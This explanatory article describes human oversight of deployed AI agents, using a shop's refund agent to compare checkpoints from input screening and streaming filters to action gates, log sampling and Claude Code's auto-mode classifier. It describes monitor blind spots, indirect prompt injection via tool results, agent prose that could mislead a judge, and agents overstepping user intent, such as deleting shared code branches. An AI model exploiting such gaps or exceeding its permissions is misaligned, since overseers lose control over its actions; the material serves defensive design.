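# Human oversight of deployed AI models: where outputs can be checked, and what changes when the model is an external service

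## What is a deployment pipeline, and who runs the model in it?

Human oversight of an AI system means that at least one person supervises it, usually with the authority to change how it runs or what effects it has. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) use this definition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* and take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists the activities involved: monitoring the system, validating its output, intervening, and overriding it.

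A company that uses an AI model usually builds a chain of programs, called the deployment pipeline, that carries a user's request to the model and carries the result back. The organisation that uses the system in its own work or product is the deployer. Some deployers run every program in the pipeline themselves. Others buy access to a model that another company runs, so their staff can inspect and stop only what passes through their own part of the pipeline.

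### One request, from a complaint to a refund

For example, a customer might write to an online shop's support assistant that a parcel never arrived and ask for a refund. The shop's application, which is ordinary software, receives the message and assembles a prompt, the full text that goes to the model. Besides the customer's message, the prompt contains the shop's standing instructions, the conversation so far, perhaps the order record, and descriptions of any tools the model may use. The model reads and writes text as tokens, chunks about the size of a short word or part of a long one. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, and tool descriptions count towards the bill, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*.

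Many deployers then send the prompt to a gateway, a program that all traffic to and from the model must pass through. A gateway can keep a copy of the message, remove a card number or refuse to forward the request. A shop whose application calls the model directly has no gateway.

The model server comes next. It is a machine, or a rack of machines, running serving software. This software loads the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and uses them to calculate which tokens are likely to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The answer then goes back through the gateway to the application, which shows it to the customer.

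So far the assistant has only produced text. To pay the refund it needs a tool, which is software that the application makes available to the model. OpenAI's guide includes refunds for lost orders among its examples. The application sends the model the prompt and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The application's code carries out the refund and sends the result to the model in a second request, and the model then returns either a reply for the customer or another tool call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same division of labour for the Claude models: "The model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary application code is therefore in control after the model returns the tool call and before any money moves.

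How much control the shop has before a tool call runs depends on how its code is written. OpenAI advises developers not to let the model fill in values that the application already knows. If the customer has opened the page for a particular order, the shop's code can supply the order number itself, so the model can trigger a refund but cannot attach it to the wrong order. OpenAI also offers a strict mode that makes a tool call fit the declared format. This prevents malformed requests but not wrong values, since a refund of ten times the right amount can still fit the format. One response may also contain several tool calls, so code that inspects only the first will miss the rest.

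### The program around the model

If the application repeats this exchange many times for one task, the model becomes an agent, meaning a model run in a loop that lets it take actions through software tools. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an agent that files receipts from a business trip without following a scripted sequence of steps. The agent transcribes each photo, finds the amount and vendor, assigns a category and submits the expense. If the system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding a nightly cap, the agent may stop to ask whether it should fetch the company's expense policy before trying again.

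The program that runs the loop goes by the name of harness. It assembles the prompts, offers the tools, passes on results and decides when to stop. In the expenses example, the harness is where a company would put a rule that the agent must never submit anything without the user's confirmation. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write the whole arrangement as

S = (M, H, E, U)

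where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which actions have their effects, and U the person or institution that delegates authority. In the refund case U is the shop. People whom the system affects without having delegated anything to it, such as a courier who gets the blame for the lost parcel, stand outside U, and Zhu and Cai argue that they need their own routes to notice and complaint.

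The separation is useful because approving M provides little assurance about S. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, cites an older demonstration in which an iterative loop around GPT-3.5 raised its score on a coding test from 48.1% to 95.1% without changing the model. The test is long out of date, but the inference still holds. Liu divides the harness into eight layers, each with a design question. The most important layer for oversight determines when a proposed action may be carried out. Without permission checks at that layer, a harness will carry out destructive actions as readily as harmless ones.

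### What an overseer needs in order to intervene

A checkpoint is any point in the pipeline where a person or a program can review, modify or block an input, output or action. Checkpoints can be at the prompt, the answer or the tool call, among other places. For example, a shop employee could review a proposed 200-euro refund and approve it, reduce it to 20 euros, or refuse it. A checkpoint that holds a tool call until someone approves it is an action gate.

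Having a person at the checkpoint doesn't make the checkpoint work. Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer has causal power over the system or its effects, knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what would avert it, has self-control, and has intentions that fit the role. The last of these is a matter of whom the deployer hires and how it treats them. Applied to a pipeline, the others come down to three conditions:

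- the overseer can see the item;
- the overseer can hold it before it takes effect;
- the overseer has the time and the authority to decide.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. The shop employee may see "refund issued" but not the amount or the reason. Or the screen may show everything, but the payment goes out before the page finishes loading. Sterz and colleagues call a control that makes no difference a "pseudo-option", and their clearest example is a stop button that doesn't work. Zhu and Cai make a similar point about agents, describing asking a person after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control". Time and authority are easier to overlook because system diagrams don't show them. An employee who has four seconds per refund, or whose manager reverses every refusal, has no real say over refunds even if the button works.

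*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a review episode that closely fits these conditions. The software pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. Of these steps, the pause is the one a deployer can't add later unless it controls the program that executes the action.

### Before, during or after

Discussions of oversight often use the phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" loosely, but *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines them precisely. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without their contribution, a role Baum and Laux compare to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process finishes by default but they can prevent, modify or override the result, which makes the role more like a switch. An older scale of automation puts "the computer acts if the human approves"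 and "the computer gives the human limited time to veto" at adjacent levels, but Baum and Laux hold that the two differ in kind. For example, when the shop employee goes to lunch, refunds stop if each one needs approval but continue if the employee only has a window to veto them.

People can also review outputs after the fact. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) covers a setting in which tutors read records of students' chats with an AI system and give structured feedback on its answers. The students have already read those answers, so the feedback can only improve later ones. Baum and Laux class such periodic review as a delayed form of supervision on the loop. They distinguish it from live supervision by whether someone can still intervene before the output takes effect, not by how many hours pass. If the shop collects refunds all day and pays them at midnight, a clerk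 who checks the batch at eleven counts as a live supervisor. Baum and Laux also describe an anticipatory form, in which people set limits beforehand, such as a 50-euro cap on automatic refunds, and revise them in the light of experience.

Definitions of human oversight differ. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* treats the human in the loop as a common approach to oversight, and traces the idea to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. Baum and Laux reserve "human oversight" for a role on the loop, because a person who must click "approve" for the process to continue is part of the process. Their definition is too narrow for ordinary usage, but they seem right to warn that a person may approve everything without checking it, even though an approval step guarantees a pause.

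Real products mix these modes. Anthropic lets users set each kind of action to always allowed, needing approval or blocked, so an agent can read a calendar freely but need approval to send an invitation. For long tasks, where users tend to tune out repeated prompts, its coding product can instead present a whole plan for approval, and the user can still interrupt while the agent carries it out. In Baum and Laux's terms, the user is then in the loop for the plan and on the loop for each step. Zhu and Cai point out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in one tool call, while a person who sees every call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe another pattern, in which the agent runs unattended until a risk signal, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation, makes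 the harness stop and prompt the user.

### Who runs which part

Where the shop can put a checkpoint depends on who operates each program. So far we have assumed that it can put one anywhere, but there is a range of possible arrangements.

At one end, the deployer runs the model on its own hardware. This requires an open-weight model, one whose weights others can download and run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calls this local hosting, and uses self-hosting for a wider category that also includes running the model on machines rented from a cloud company. In either case the model is self-hosted, meaning the deployer controls the weights and the serving software, even if someone else owns the machines.

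In some pipelines, another company, the service provider, runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it. The deployer reaches this external service through an API, an interface that programs use to exchange requests and responses. If the model is open-weight, the deployer could in principle leave the provider and run the same weights elsewhere. If it is closed, the deployer can reach it only through its developer or a cloud platform that offers it.

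In the most outsourced deployments, the service provider runs the agent as well as the model. Zhou and colleagues describe coding agents that carry out each task in a dedicated cloud sandbox, an isolated workspace with its own files and network limits. It is also common for the provider to run only part of the agent. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which the customer's application executes, from server tools, such as web search and code execution, which Anthropic executes on its own infrastructure. The customer's application contains no code that handles calls to server tools. There is still a moment between the model's request and the action, but it occurs on the service provider's machines.

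| Arrangement | Weights | Serving software | Agent loop | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights on own hardware | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Open weights on rented machines | Deployer, on a cloud company's hardware | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer; the cloud company has records of machine use |
| Open weights served by another company | Service provider, though others can download the same weights | Service provider | Deployer | Split: the deployer can log its requests, the responses and its tool calls; the service provider controls the server logs |
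| Closed model through an API or cloud platform | Developer or cloud platform | Developer or cloud platform | Usually the deployer; partly the service provider where server tools are in use | Split in the same way |
| Agent run wholly by the service provider | Service provider | Service provider | Service provider | Service provider; the deployer has what the service provider shows or exports |

The last row is the pure case, and products differ in how much of the loop they open to the customer.

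The top row is still not the obvious choice. Solaiman and colleagues say local hosting offers privacy, control, freedom to adapt the model and the assurance of always using the same version. They also estimate that the graphics processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, cost at least 200,000 dollars with the weights stored at reduced precision and 300,000 at the original precision, before servers, electricity and staff. Those are early-2025 prices for a model that newer ones have overtaken, and small models could already run on a personal computer. Still, a shop with a few hundred complaints a month will probably prefer to pay by the token and avoid maintenance. Using an external host can also be safer, because the host can watch for misuse, which outsiders can hardly do on a private machine. Liu worries, however, that institutions with little engineering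 capacity may come to depend on hosted systems that are hard to inspect, modify or replace.

The table is useful for oversight because its columns can vary independently. A shop that uses a closed model through an API has no access to the weights, but it can hold every refund because its own code pays the money. If the service provider runs the agent loop instead, the shop may still have a readable record of each refund but no longer be able to stop one. The question is which of the three conditions fails as control moves away from the deployer's own machines: seeing the item, holding it, or having the time and authority to decide.

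## Where can an output be reviewed, changed or blocked?

Suppose the lost parcel held goods worth 40 euros. The shop's agent reads the complaint, looks up the order, drafts a reply ("we are refunding 400 euros") and, in the same response, calls the refund tool for 400 euros. The call has the correct format and the right order, but the wrong amount.

The shop may have told the model in its standing instructions never to refund more than the order total. This probably makes the error rarer, but it isn't a checkpoint, as Microsoft points out in introducing its Agent Control Specification, an open format for rules that govern agents. The model reads the instruction in the same stream as the customer's message and the rest of the prompt, so nothing enforces the limit unless a person or a separate piece of code checks the refund.

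Published lists of where that code can go differ in detail. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, lists four points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The Agent Control Specification lists eight, adding the points before and after each call to the model and at the start and end of a session. Both lists cover only the agent's run. A shop can also intervene after the run has ended, or limit how many customers the agent serves.

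| Checkpoint | What it has to go on | What it can do | Would it catch the 400 euros? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of the user's input | The customer's message | Block or edit it | No, the amount doesn't exist yet |
| Screening of documents and tool results | Text and data fetched for the model | Withhold or edit them | Only if the order record is wrong |
| Filtering of streamed text | A stretch of the reply at a time | Cut the reply short | Very unlikely |
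| Filtering of the finished text | The whole reply | Block or rewrite it | Yes, if it also has the order record, but perhaps after the payment |
| Action gate | The tool, the order number and the amount | Approve, change or refuse the call | Yes, with a one-line rule |
| Delayed execution and undo | The queue of pending refunds | Cancel a refund, or try to get the money back | Yes, if anyone checks the queue |
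| Sampled review of logs | Full records of some past cases | Improve later cases | Probably not this one |
| Staged release, rollback and shut-off | Results over many cases | Limit, restore or stop the agent | No, but it limits how many more follow |

### Screening what goes into the model

Input screening usually runs a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, on the customer's message. If the classifier in Foundry detects an attempt to make the model ignore its rules, Foundry blocks the message before it reaches the model and stops the interaction. Microsoft estimates that screening adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where checks run, depending on the length of the text and the number of active controls. This delay is hardly noticeable for one message, but if an agent makes ten tool calls, with a check before and after each, the checks would add one to two seconds.

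A deployer can check the user's input while the model is already working, so that the check adds less delay. TrueFoundry, which sells an AI gateway, does this and cancels the model request if the input fails the check. OpenAI recommends parallel checks where speed matters more than avoiding wasted work. With an agent, the wasted work could include a tool call, so the deployer would want the check to finish before any tool runs.

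Input screening doesn't help with the refund, because the complaint is honest and polite and the error arises later. Screening guards against bad requests, so it misses any mistake the model makes in answering a good one.

The order record, the courier's tracking page and the shop's returns policy also enter the prompt. They can contain text that redirects the model, which is called indirect prompt injection. Zhu and Cai point out that once a model has credentials, this can cause a data leak or an unauthorised change as well as a bad answer. Foundry can scan everything a tool returns and stop the agent before suspicious content enters its memory. However, this control works only with tools on Microsoft's supported list, and has no effect on other tools even when the deployer has switched it on.

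Screening at this point could catch the refund only if the error is already in the order record. If a clerk typed 400 instead of 40, a rule that compares the record with the card payment would find the mismatch before the model reads the record. A classifier for injected instructions would miss it, because a wrong price isn't an instruction. If the record correctly shows 40 and the model misread it, screening the record would find no error.

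### Filtering the reply while it streams

Most chat products stream their replies, so text appears on the screen as the model produces it. A buffered filter holds back a stretch of text, checks it and then releases it, while a parallel filter lets the text through and checks it in the background.

Buffering delays the start of the answer. If the model produces 80 tokens a second and the filter holds back the first 200, the customer waits 2.5 seconds for the first word, plus the time the check takes. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, part of the manual for its open-source filtering software, gives 200 tokens as the default chunk size. It also suggests 50 tokens for low latency, which would cut the wait to about 0.6 seconds at this speed, and 300 for more cautious filtering, which would raise it to 3.75 seconds. Smaller chunks mean more checks (20 for a 1,000-token answer at 50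 tokens each, against 5 at 200) and less text to judge in each one.

The software includes the last 50 tokens of each chunk in the check of the next, so the second check covers tokens 151 to 400, although the customer receives only tokens 201 to 400 from it. This allows a single check to cover a sentence that crosses the boundary between chunks. But if a long reply mentions "your 40-euro order" in the opening line and "400 euros" 300 tokens later, no single check contains both.

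Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a commercial filter from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, can filter streamed responses synchronously or asynchronously. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default is synchronous mode, which buffers and scans each chunk before the user gets it. Asynchronous mode sends chunks immediately, with no added delay. If the filter then finds inappropriate content, it blocks the chunks that follow, but the user may already have read the offending part. AWS doesn't support masking sensitive information in this mode, presumably because the information would already be on the user's screen.

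With the parallel option in Microsoft's service, up to about 1,000 characters can appear after a violation before the warning arrives, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. At four characters per token, that is roughly 250 tokens, or three seconds of output at our assumed speed. The customer's application then has to remove text it has already displayed. Microsoft suggests the parallel option for internal development tools and creative-writing assistants, and the buffered default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

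The names of the settings can mislead. NVIDIA's software has an option, on by default, that sends each chunk to the user before checking it. But in the manual's diagrams, the buffer fills first whether the option is on or off. If the software works as drawn, the option saves only the running time of the check, not the 2.5-second wait, so the deployer gives up the protection for very little speed. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a much shorter default interval of 50 characters between checks. That is about a dozen tokens, or 0.15 seconds, but it is often less than a sentence.

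The trade-off is smaller for a shop whose support replies are short. A 150-token reply is complete in under two seconds, before a 200-token buffer fills, so the shop has little reason to choose the parallel mode.

Neither mode is likely to catch the 400-euro error, because commercial filters are designed to detect other problems. Foundry's list of risks includes hate, violence, self-harm, personal data and copyrighted text. The closest entry is groundedness, meaning whether an answer agrees with its source material, but Microsoft doesn't yet offer it for agents.

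### Filtering the finished reply

If the filter gets the whole reply, it can compare the beginning with the end, and the shop's code can supply the order record to check the reply against. But the customer sees nothing until the model has finished. At 80 tokens a second, a 400-token reply takes five seconds to generate before the check can start. If the reply fails the check, the shop still pays for the tokens.

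Output filters that need the complete response don't work with streaming. TrueFoundry's gateway, for example, skips its output checks when the application requests streaming. A developer who turns on streaming to make the assistant feel faster therefore also turns off the output filter. TrueFoundry documents this, but the person who changes the setting may not have read that page.

A filter may also be set to flag a reply without blocking it. Foundry lets a deployer choose whether to block a flagged reply or only annotate it. The annotation is a note to the application, and it protects people only if the shop's code reads it and acts on it.

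A check with access to the order record would detect the mismatch between 400 and 40. But it only controls the text, and the refund is issued through the tool call. In the usual agent loop, the model writes its message to the customer after the tool has returned a result, so a filter on the final message would block the announcement only after the refund had been paid. In our example, the draft and the call arrive together, so the shop's code could hold both until the draft passes, if a developer has written it to do so.

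### Holding the tool call

At the action gate, the amount is in a labelled field next to an order number, rather than in a sentence, so the code can look up what the customer paid. The rule "refund no more than the payment" catches the error every time and takes a few milliseconds to run. TrueFoundry notes that this delay adds directly to the time of the call, because the tool can't start until the check has passed. But a refused call has no side effects to clean up.

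A control on tool calls has to check for the relevant problem. Microsoft's example scans a call's content for hateful language, so it would let a 400-euro refund through. In Foundry, the controls assigned to an agent completely replace those assigned to its underlying model, so tool calls go unscanned if the agent's controls don't cover them, even if the model's do.

A rule must also be more exact than the instructions people give. Zhu and Cai use the example of "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and doesn't say whether a non-refundable ticket is acceptable. They want a layer that turns such a request into limits a machine can enforce: named resources, permitted operations, caps on value and time, and conditions under which a person must approve. For the shop, this could mean one refund per order, to the original card, up to the amount paid and within 60 days of delivery. They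 also separate the model's proposal from the harness's decision and from the final authorisation by the service that carries out the action. If the payment service refuses refunds larger than the original charge, it will block an oversized refund that a bug in the shop's gate lets through.

When a person has to approve an action, the software must stop and wait for the decision. OpenAI's developer kit lets a developer mark a tool as needing approval, such as one that cancels a customer's order. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* says that the run then pauses, returns a list of the tool calls awaiting a decision and can resume later from its saved state. If one agent has called another, the inner agent's approval request appears in the outer run, so the reviewer doesn't have to watch both.

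The wait may last thirty seconds or a whole weekend, and in that time a colleague may, for example, refund the customer by phone. Zhu and Cai mention that some write operations are not idempotent, meaning that performing them twice has a different effect from performing them once. A refund is one such operation, so the gate should check the order again when the run resumes.

Plausible mistakes get past a gate. A refund of 40 euros for a parcel that did arrive satisfies every rule above, and so does a refund of 35 euros where 40 was due. An employee who opens the courier's tracking page might notice the first mistake, but only if the approval screen gives them a reason to look. The gate must also cover every route to the payment. If the agent can issue refunds through the shop's administration website with mouse and keyboard, the software there receives clicks rather than a labelled amount.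 Zhu and Cai recommend that deployers prefer structured calls and apply the same policy to both routes.

### Waiting, and taking it back

A simple alternative to approving every refund by hand or paying each one immediately is to accept the refund now and pay it at midnight. The customer gets a message that the refund is on its way. The delay is long but hardly affects the customer, because card refunds are slow anyway.

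A queue also contains information that no single call does. If a reviewer sorts the day's refunds by their ratio to order value, the 400-euro refund comes first, at ten times the value of its order. The same list would show that the agent has refunded one address six times. But the delay helps only if a person or program checks the queue before the refunds go out. Otherwise, the wrong refund still goes out, at midnight instead of noon. Some actions, such as blocking a stolen card, can't wait in a queue.

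Undoing an action is a weaker safeguard than delaying it. Undo works best in software development, where Zhu and Cai point to tools that record every change and can often restore the earlier version. But much of what a shop's agent does affects people outside the shop's systems. The shop can reverse the entry in its own books within seconds, but to recover 360 euros it has to write to a customer who may have spent the money. It also can't make someone forget an email they have read. Even a lookup may be irreversible because, as Zhu and Cai note, an operation that only reads data can disclose something sensitive.

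### Reading the logs afterwards

*Designing Realtime Guardrails*, from the monitoring software company Arize, distinguishes guardrails, which run in the path of the request and can block or rewrite it, from evaluators, which run afterwards and measure quality without blocking anything. By this definition, log review is evaluation, whether a person or a program does it. It adds no delay and can draw on the full record, including what the customer wrote the next day.

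Deployers usually read only a sample, and the arithmetic of sampling is discouraging for single errors. Suppose the shop pays 1,000 refunds a day, 1% of them at ten times the right amount, and an employee reads a random 2%. The chance that she reads any particular wrong refund is 2%. With ten such refunds a day, and assuming that she recognises each one she reads, the chance that she has found at least one after n days is

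1 − 0.98^(10n)

which comes to 64% after five days and 95% after fifteen. By then the agent has made 150 wrong refunds and overpaid by 54,000 euros. Sampling will find a recurring fault eventually, but it is a poor way to find an expensive one.

The shop could catch refunds larger than the order more reliably by searching all the logs than by reading a random sample, but the same check could be a rule at the action gate, where it would prevent the loss. Random samples are useful for finding faults that nobody has thought to search for. Zhu and Cai regard a persuasive transcript as weaker evidence than a verified final state, so each sampled case should include the payment record alongside the agent's account of what it did.

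### Releasing in stages, rolling back, shutting off

A new version of the agent can start with a small share of the customers. If it handles 5% of the refunds, it issues 50 a day, and a 1% fault produces about one wrong refund every two days instead of ten a day. But a smaller share also gives less evidence about the error rate. If a shop watches for three days before moving everyone over, there is a 22% chance (0.99^150) that it will see no errors in the 150 refunds and release the fault. It would need about 300 refunds without an error, which takes six days, to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Zhu and Cai propose a related sequence for agents that move from simulations to real settings. Developers would first establish that the agent works and recovers from errors where they can inspect everything, then give it a limited real interface behind hard limits before widening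 its scope.

Rollback means returning to the previous version, which for an agent includes the prompt, tool descriptions and harness as well as the model. It protects only future customers, and it is possible only if the old version still exists.

Shutting off an agent can take more than closing the chat window, which doesn't necessarily stop a scheduled job or cancel the agent's access to the payment system. Zhu and Cai distinguish lasting authority from lasting memory, and they want people to be able to revoke credentials and restore a safe state. For the shop, the most useful switch may be one that withdraws the refund tool but leaves the assistant answering questions. Whoever uses it should check for half-finished work. If the agent stopped after paying a refund but before marking the order as refunded, the next employee may pay it again.

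### Which actions should wait for a person?

A person can approve an action before it runs, review it after it has run, or step in only on a risk signal.

Approval before execution gives the most protection but takes the most time. If each approval takes 30 seconds, reviewing 1,000 refunds a day is a full-time job of more than eight hours, and a reviewer may not be able to stay attentive throughout.

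Review after execution works well when the result stays contained until a person accepts it. Zhu and Cai describe coding agents that work in an isolated environment and hand back their changes for review. This kind of review is less suited to refunds, because the money may already have reached the customer's bank.

The third pattern, the risk signal that Zhou and colleagues describe, takes far less of a person's time. In the Agent Control Specification, a rule can return "escalate" as well as allow, warn or deny. If 3% of refunds meet the condition for escalation, the reviewer's work falls from eight hours to about fifteen minutes. Whether the reviewer sees a wrong refund then depends on the condition. A rule that escalates refunds above 500 euros would miss the one in our example, but a rule that escalates refunds larger than the customer's payment would catch it.

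The usual advice is to place gates according to how reversible an action is and how much harm it could do. The reasoning can be written as a comparison. A gate is worth having for a type of action if

p × d × L × (1 − r) > c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer notices, L the loss, r the share of the loss that the shop would have recovered later without the gate, and c the cost of the review, including the delay. Take p as 1%, d as 90%, L as 360 euros and c as 50 cents, all invented for illustration. If nothing is recoverable, the left side is 3.24 euros and the gate pays for itself six times over. If the shop would get back 90% of the loss anyway, the left side falls to 32 cents and the gate costs more than it saves. The break-even point is at about 85%.

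The weak spot in this reasoning is r. The shop can recover a loss only if it notices the loss in time and can reverse it, so r is at most the chance of noticing. If the only check is a 2% sample of the logs, r can't be much above 2%, even if every loss the shop notices can be reversed. Customers promptly report missing refunds, but few will report a refund that was too large. In practice, a reversible action that nobody monitors is close to an irreversible one, so people who sort actions by whether an undo function exists will put too few gates in front of them.

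The formula also uses averages, so it works well for refunds, where the worst case is a few hundred euros. It is poorly suited to actions that are almost always harmless but very occasionally ruinous. A hard limit or prior approval makes sense for such actions, even when the average loss is small.

AWS's *RAIUC04-BP02 Identify human oversight opportunities* recommends human review where errors could have significant consequences, where quality is hard to judge, or where human expertise adds something. By that standard, the shop should have a person review a customer's claim that a parcel never came when the courier's record shows that it did. It shouldn't use a person to check whether 400 exceeds 40, since code does this perfectly.

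### Ten refunds of 40 euros

Suppose the agent refunds 40 euros instead of 400 at once, but fails to register that the refund went through and tries again until it has issued ten refunds. Each call is for the right order and the right amount, stays below a 50-euro cap on automatic refunds, and is small and, in principle, reversible. The reversibility rule allows all ten because it is applied to each call separately, and the shop again pays 400 euros for a 40-euro parcel.

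Zhu and Cai describe the general problem that a series of individually permitted calls can add up to an outcome that is not permitted. For the refunds, the remedy is for the gate to check the total. The Agent Control Specification allows this because a rule can take earlier tool calls into account. However, each check is independent and has only the information that the shop's software passes to it. If that software passes only the history of the current conversation, the total resets when the customer starts a new one. The running total should therefore come from the order's payment record.

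Some chains of actions are harmful even though each step is acceptable on its own and there is no total to track. In Microsoft's example, an agent may safely post a meeting summary to a Slack channel, but the same permission becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document or the channel includes outsiders. The specification calls for labelling data by sensitivity and giving each tool a clearance, so that the gate can block a post because of what the agent read earlier. This works as long as someone has labelled the documents.

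A series of actions can also become irreversible even though each one could be undone when the agent took it. Suppose an agent cancels an order and then releases the stock. The shop can reinstate the order and reserve the stock again, but only until another customer buys the last item. The gate should therefore come before the agent releases the stock, while the shop can still restore everything, even though that step looks routine.

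Some chains have no such point. Suppose the agent tends to offer a voucher when customers are entitled to their money back. Each offer is polite, easy to correct and within the agent's permissions, but over a year the shop denies thousands of people a refund they were owed. An employee at the action gate who approves one voucher at a time is unlikely to notice. *Agent-Native Applications* argues that oversight has to cover the agent's intermediate steps as well as its final output, but even a complete view of one case isn't enough here. Someone has to compare many cases, so the log review is the checkpoint most likely to find the problem, although it would have been nearly useless against the single 400-euro refund.

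## How is an automatic checkpoint designed?

The rule that stops the 400-euro refund only has to compare two numbers. Most of what an overseer would like to check is harder to write down. No comparison of database fields shows whether a customer's message is a threat, or whether "please sort this out" was a request for a refund at all. For such questions a deployer can train a classifier on examples, or give a second language model written instructions and use it as a judge. (Some classifiers read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, but only whoever runs the model has access to those.)

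### Rules, classifiers and judges

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to run, and an auditor can read it, but it can miss cases. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets a company write rules that block certain commands or require approval for them. Anthropic warns in its documentation that these rules match commands only as written, so a rule can miss the same command in a different form.

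Many instructions don't fit into such rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code in plain language. An automatic count put the share that the product's built-in controls could enforce at 16.6%, but a comparison with 180 items labelled by two people showed that this figure was much too high. For example, whether "Never commit secrets" applies depends on what is in the file, which the permission rules don't inspect.

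To train a classifier, developers collect texts that people have labelled harmless or harmful and adjust the program until its output fits the labels. The output is usually a score, and the deployer blocks any text that scores above a chosen value. Guard models are language models further trained in this way. Several companies, including Meta (Llama Guard) and Alibaba (Qwen3Guard), publish open-weight guard models.

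A judge model needs no training. The deployer writes the policy into a prompt and can change it in an afternoon. However, every check requires a model call, and the verdict may depend on how the policy is worded.

Two error rates describe how well these designs work. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the checkpoint blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports both for three designs tested on the same 635 prompts. A conventional classifier blocked 14 of 238 harmless prompts and missed 14 of 397 violations. A language model with no training for the task blocked 85 harmless prompts and missed 61 violations. The guard introduced in the paper blocked 1 and missed 6, but its developers ran the test themselves, and one false positive in 238 is compatible with a true rate above 2%. Still, the results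 suggest that a large general model can do worse than a small classifier trained for the job.

A judge's accuracy also depends on which stage of the pipeline it checks. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes a research assistant with checks on the user's input, the plan and the finished output. With GPT-4o, now an old model, the checks missed 45% of harmful inputs but only 10% of harmful plans. Harmful plans may be easier to catch because they spell out details that a short request leaves out. However, the plan check also blocked 17% of harmless plans, about twice the rate for harmless inputs.

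### Auto mode and the actions it checks

Auto mode in Claude Code is a well-documented example of a judge at an action gate. Before it existed, users had to approve commands and file changes one by one, or switch the prompts off. Anthropic released auto mode as an optional preview on 24 March 2026, and the software developer Willison (2026) wrote about it the same day in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The mode has since become the default for interactive sessions. Anthropic's launch post, also titled *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended that users still run it in isolated environments.

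Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching code, run immediately. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has set, such as permission to run one particular test command. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, because they would let the commands that could do the most damage bypass the classifier.

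File edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because a developer can review them through version control. The current version makes an exception for certain sensitive files, such as Claude Code's own settings. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

The classifier is itself a Claude model, and its prompt contains by default more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage or sending internal data to outsiders. A company can add rules, exceptions and a list of systems it trusts. Some blocks are absolute, but the user can override others by asking for exactly that action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

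A developer's own exception can override one of the company's softer rules, so Anthropic advises using a fixed rule for anything that must never happen. The fixed rule runs before the classifier and doesn't depend on its output. The shop could divide the work the same way, using a fixed rule to check the size of a refund and a judge to check whether the customer had asked for one.

### Two stages

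For each action that reaches the classifier, a fast filter first returns a single token, yes or no. The filter is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Actions it clears run immediately. If it flags an action, the same model gets the same input with an instruction to reason carefully before answering, and this second verdict decides whether the action runs. Most actions skip this slower step. For those that need it, the server has already processed nearly all of the prompt, which limits the extra computation.

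Anthropic tested the design on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would allow. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a shared server.

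The second stage can only add misses, because it re-examines only what the filter flagged. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the conversation as consent. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to a force push, which the request didn't mention.

The 17% is based on about nine missed actions out of 52, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. 6.6% of 52 isn't a whole number of actions, so that figure may be an average over repeated runs. The 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The set therefore omits harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a classifier to detect.

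### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose because it could contain a persuasive but wrong justification, such as a claim that the user had already approved something similar. It also removes tool results because they could carry injected instructions. A separate program scans those results and adds a warning for the agent if they look suspicious.

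Anthropic found that the judge did worse on the overeager actions when it also saw the agent's prose and the tool results. Anthropic's explanation is that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the judge. A version that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

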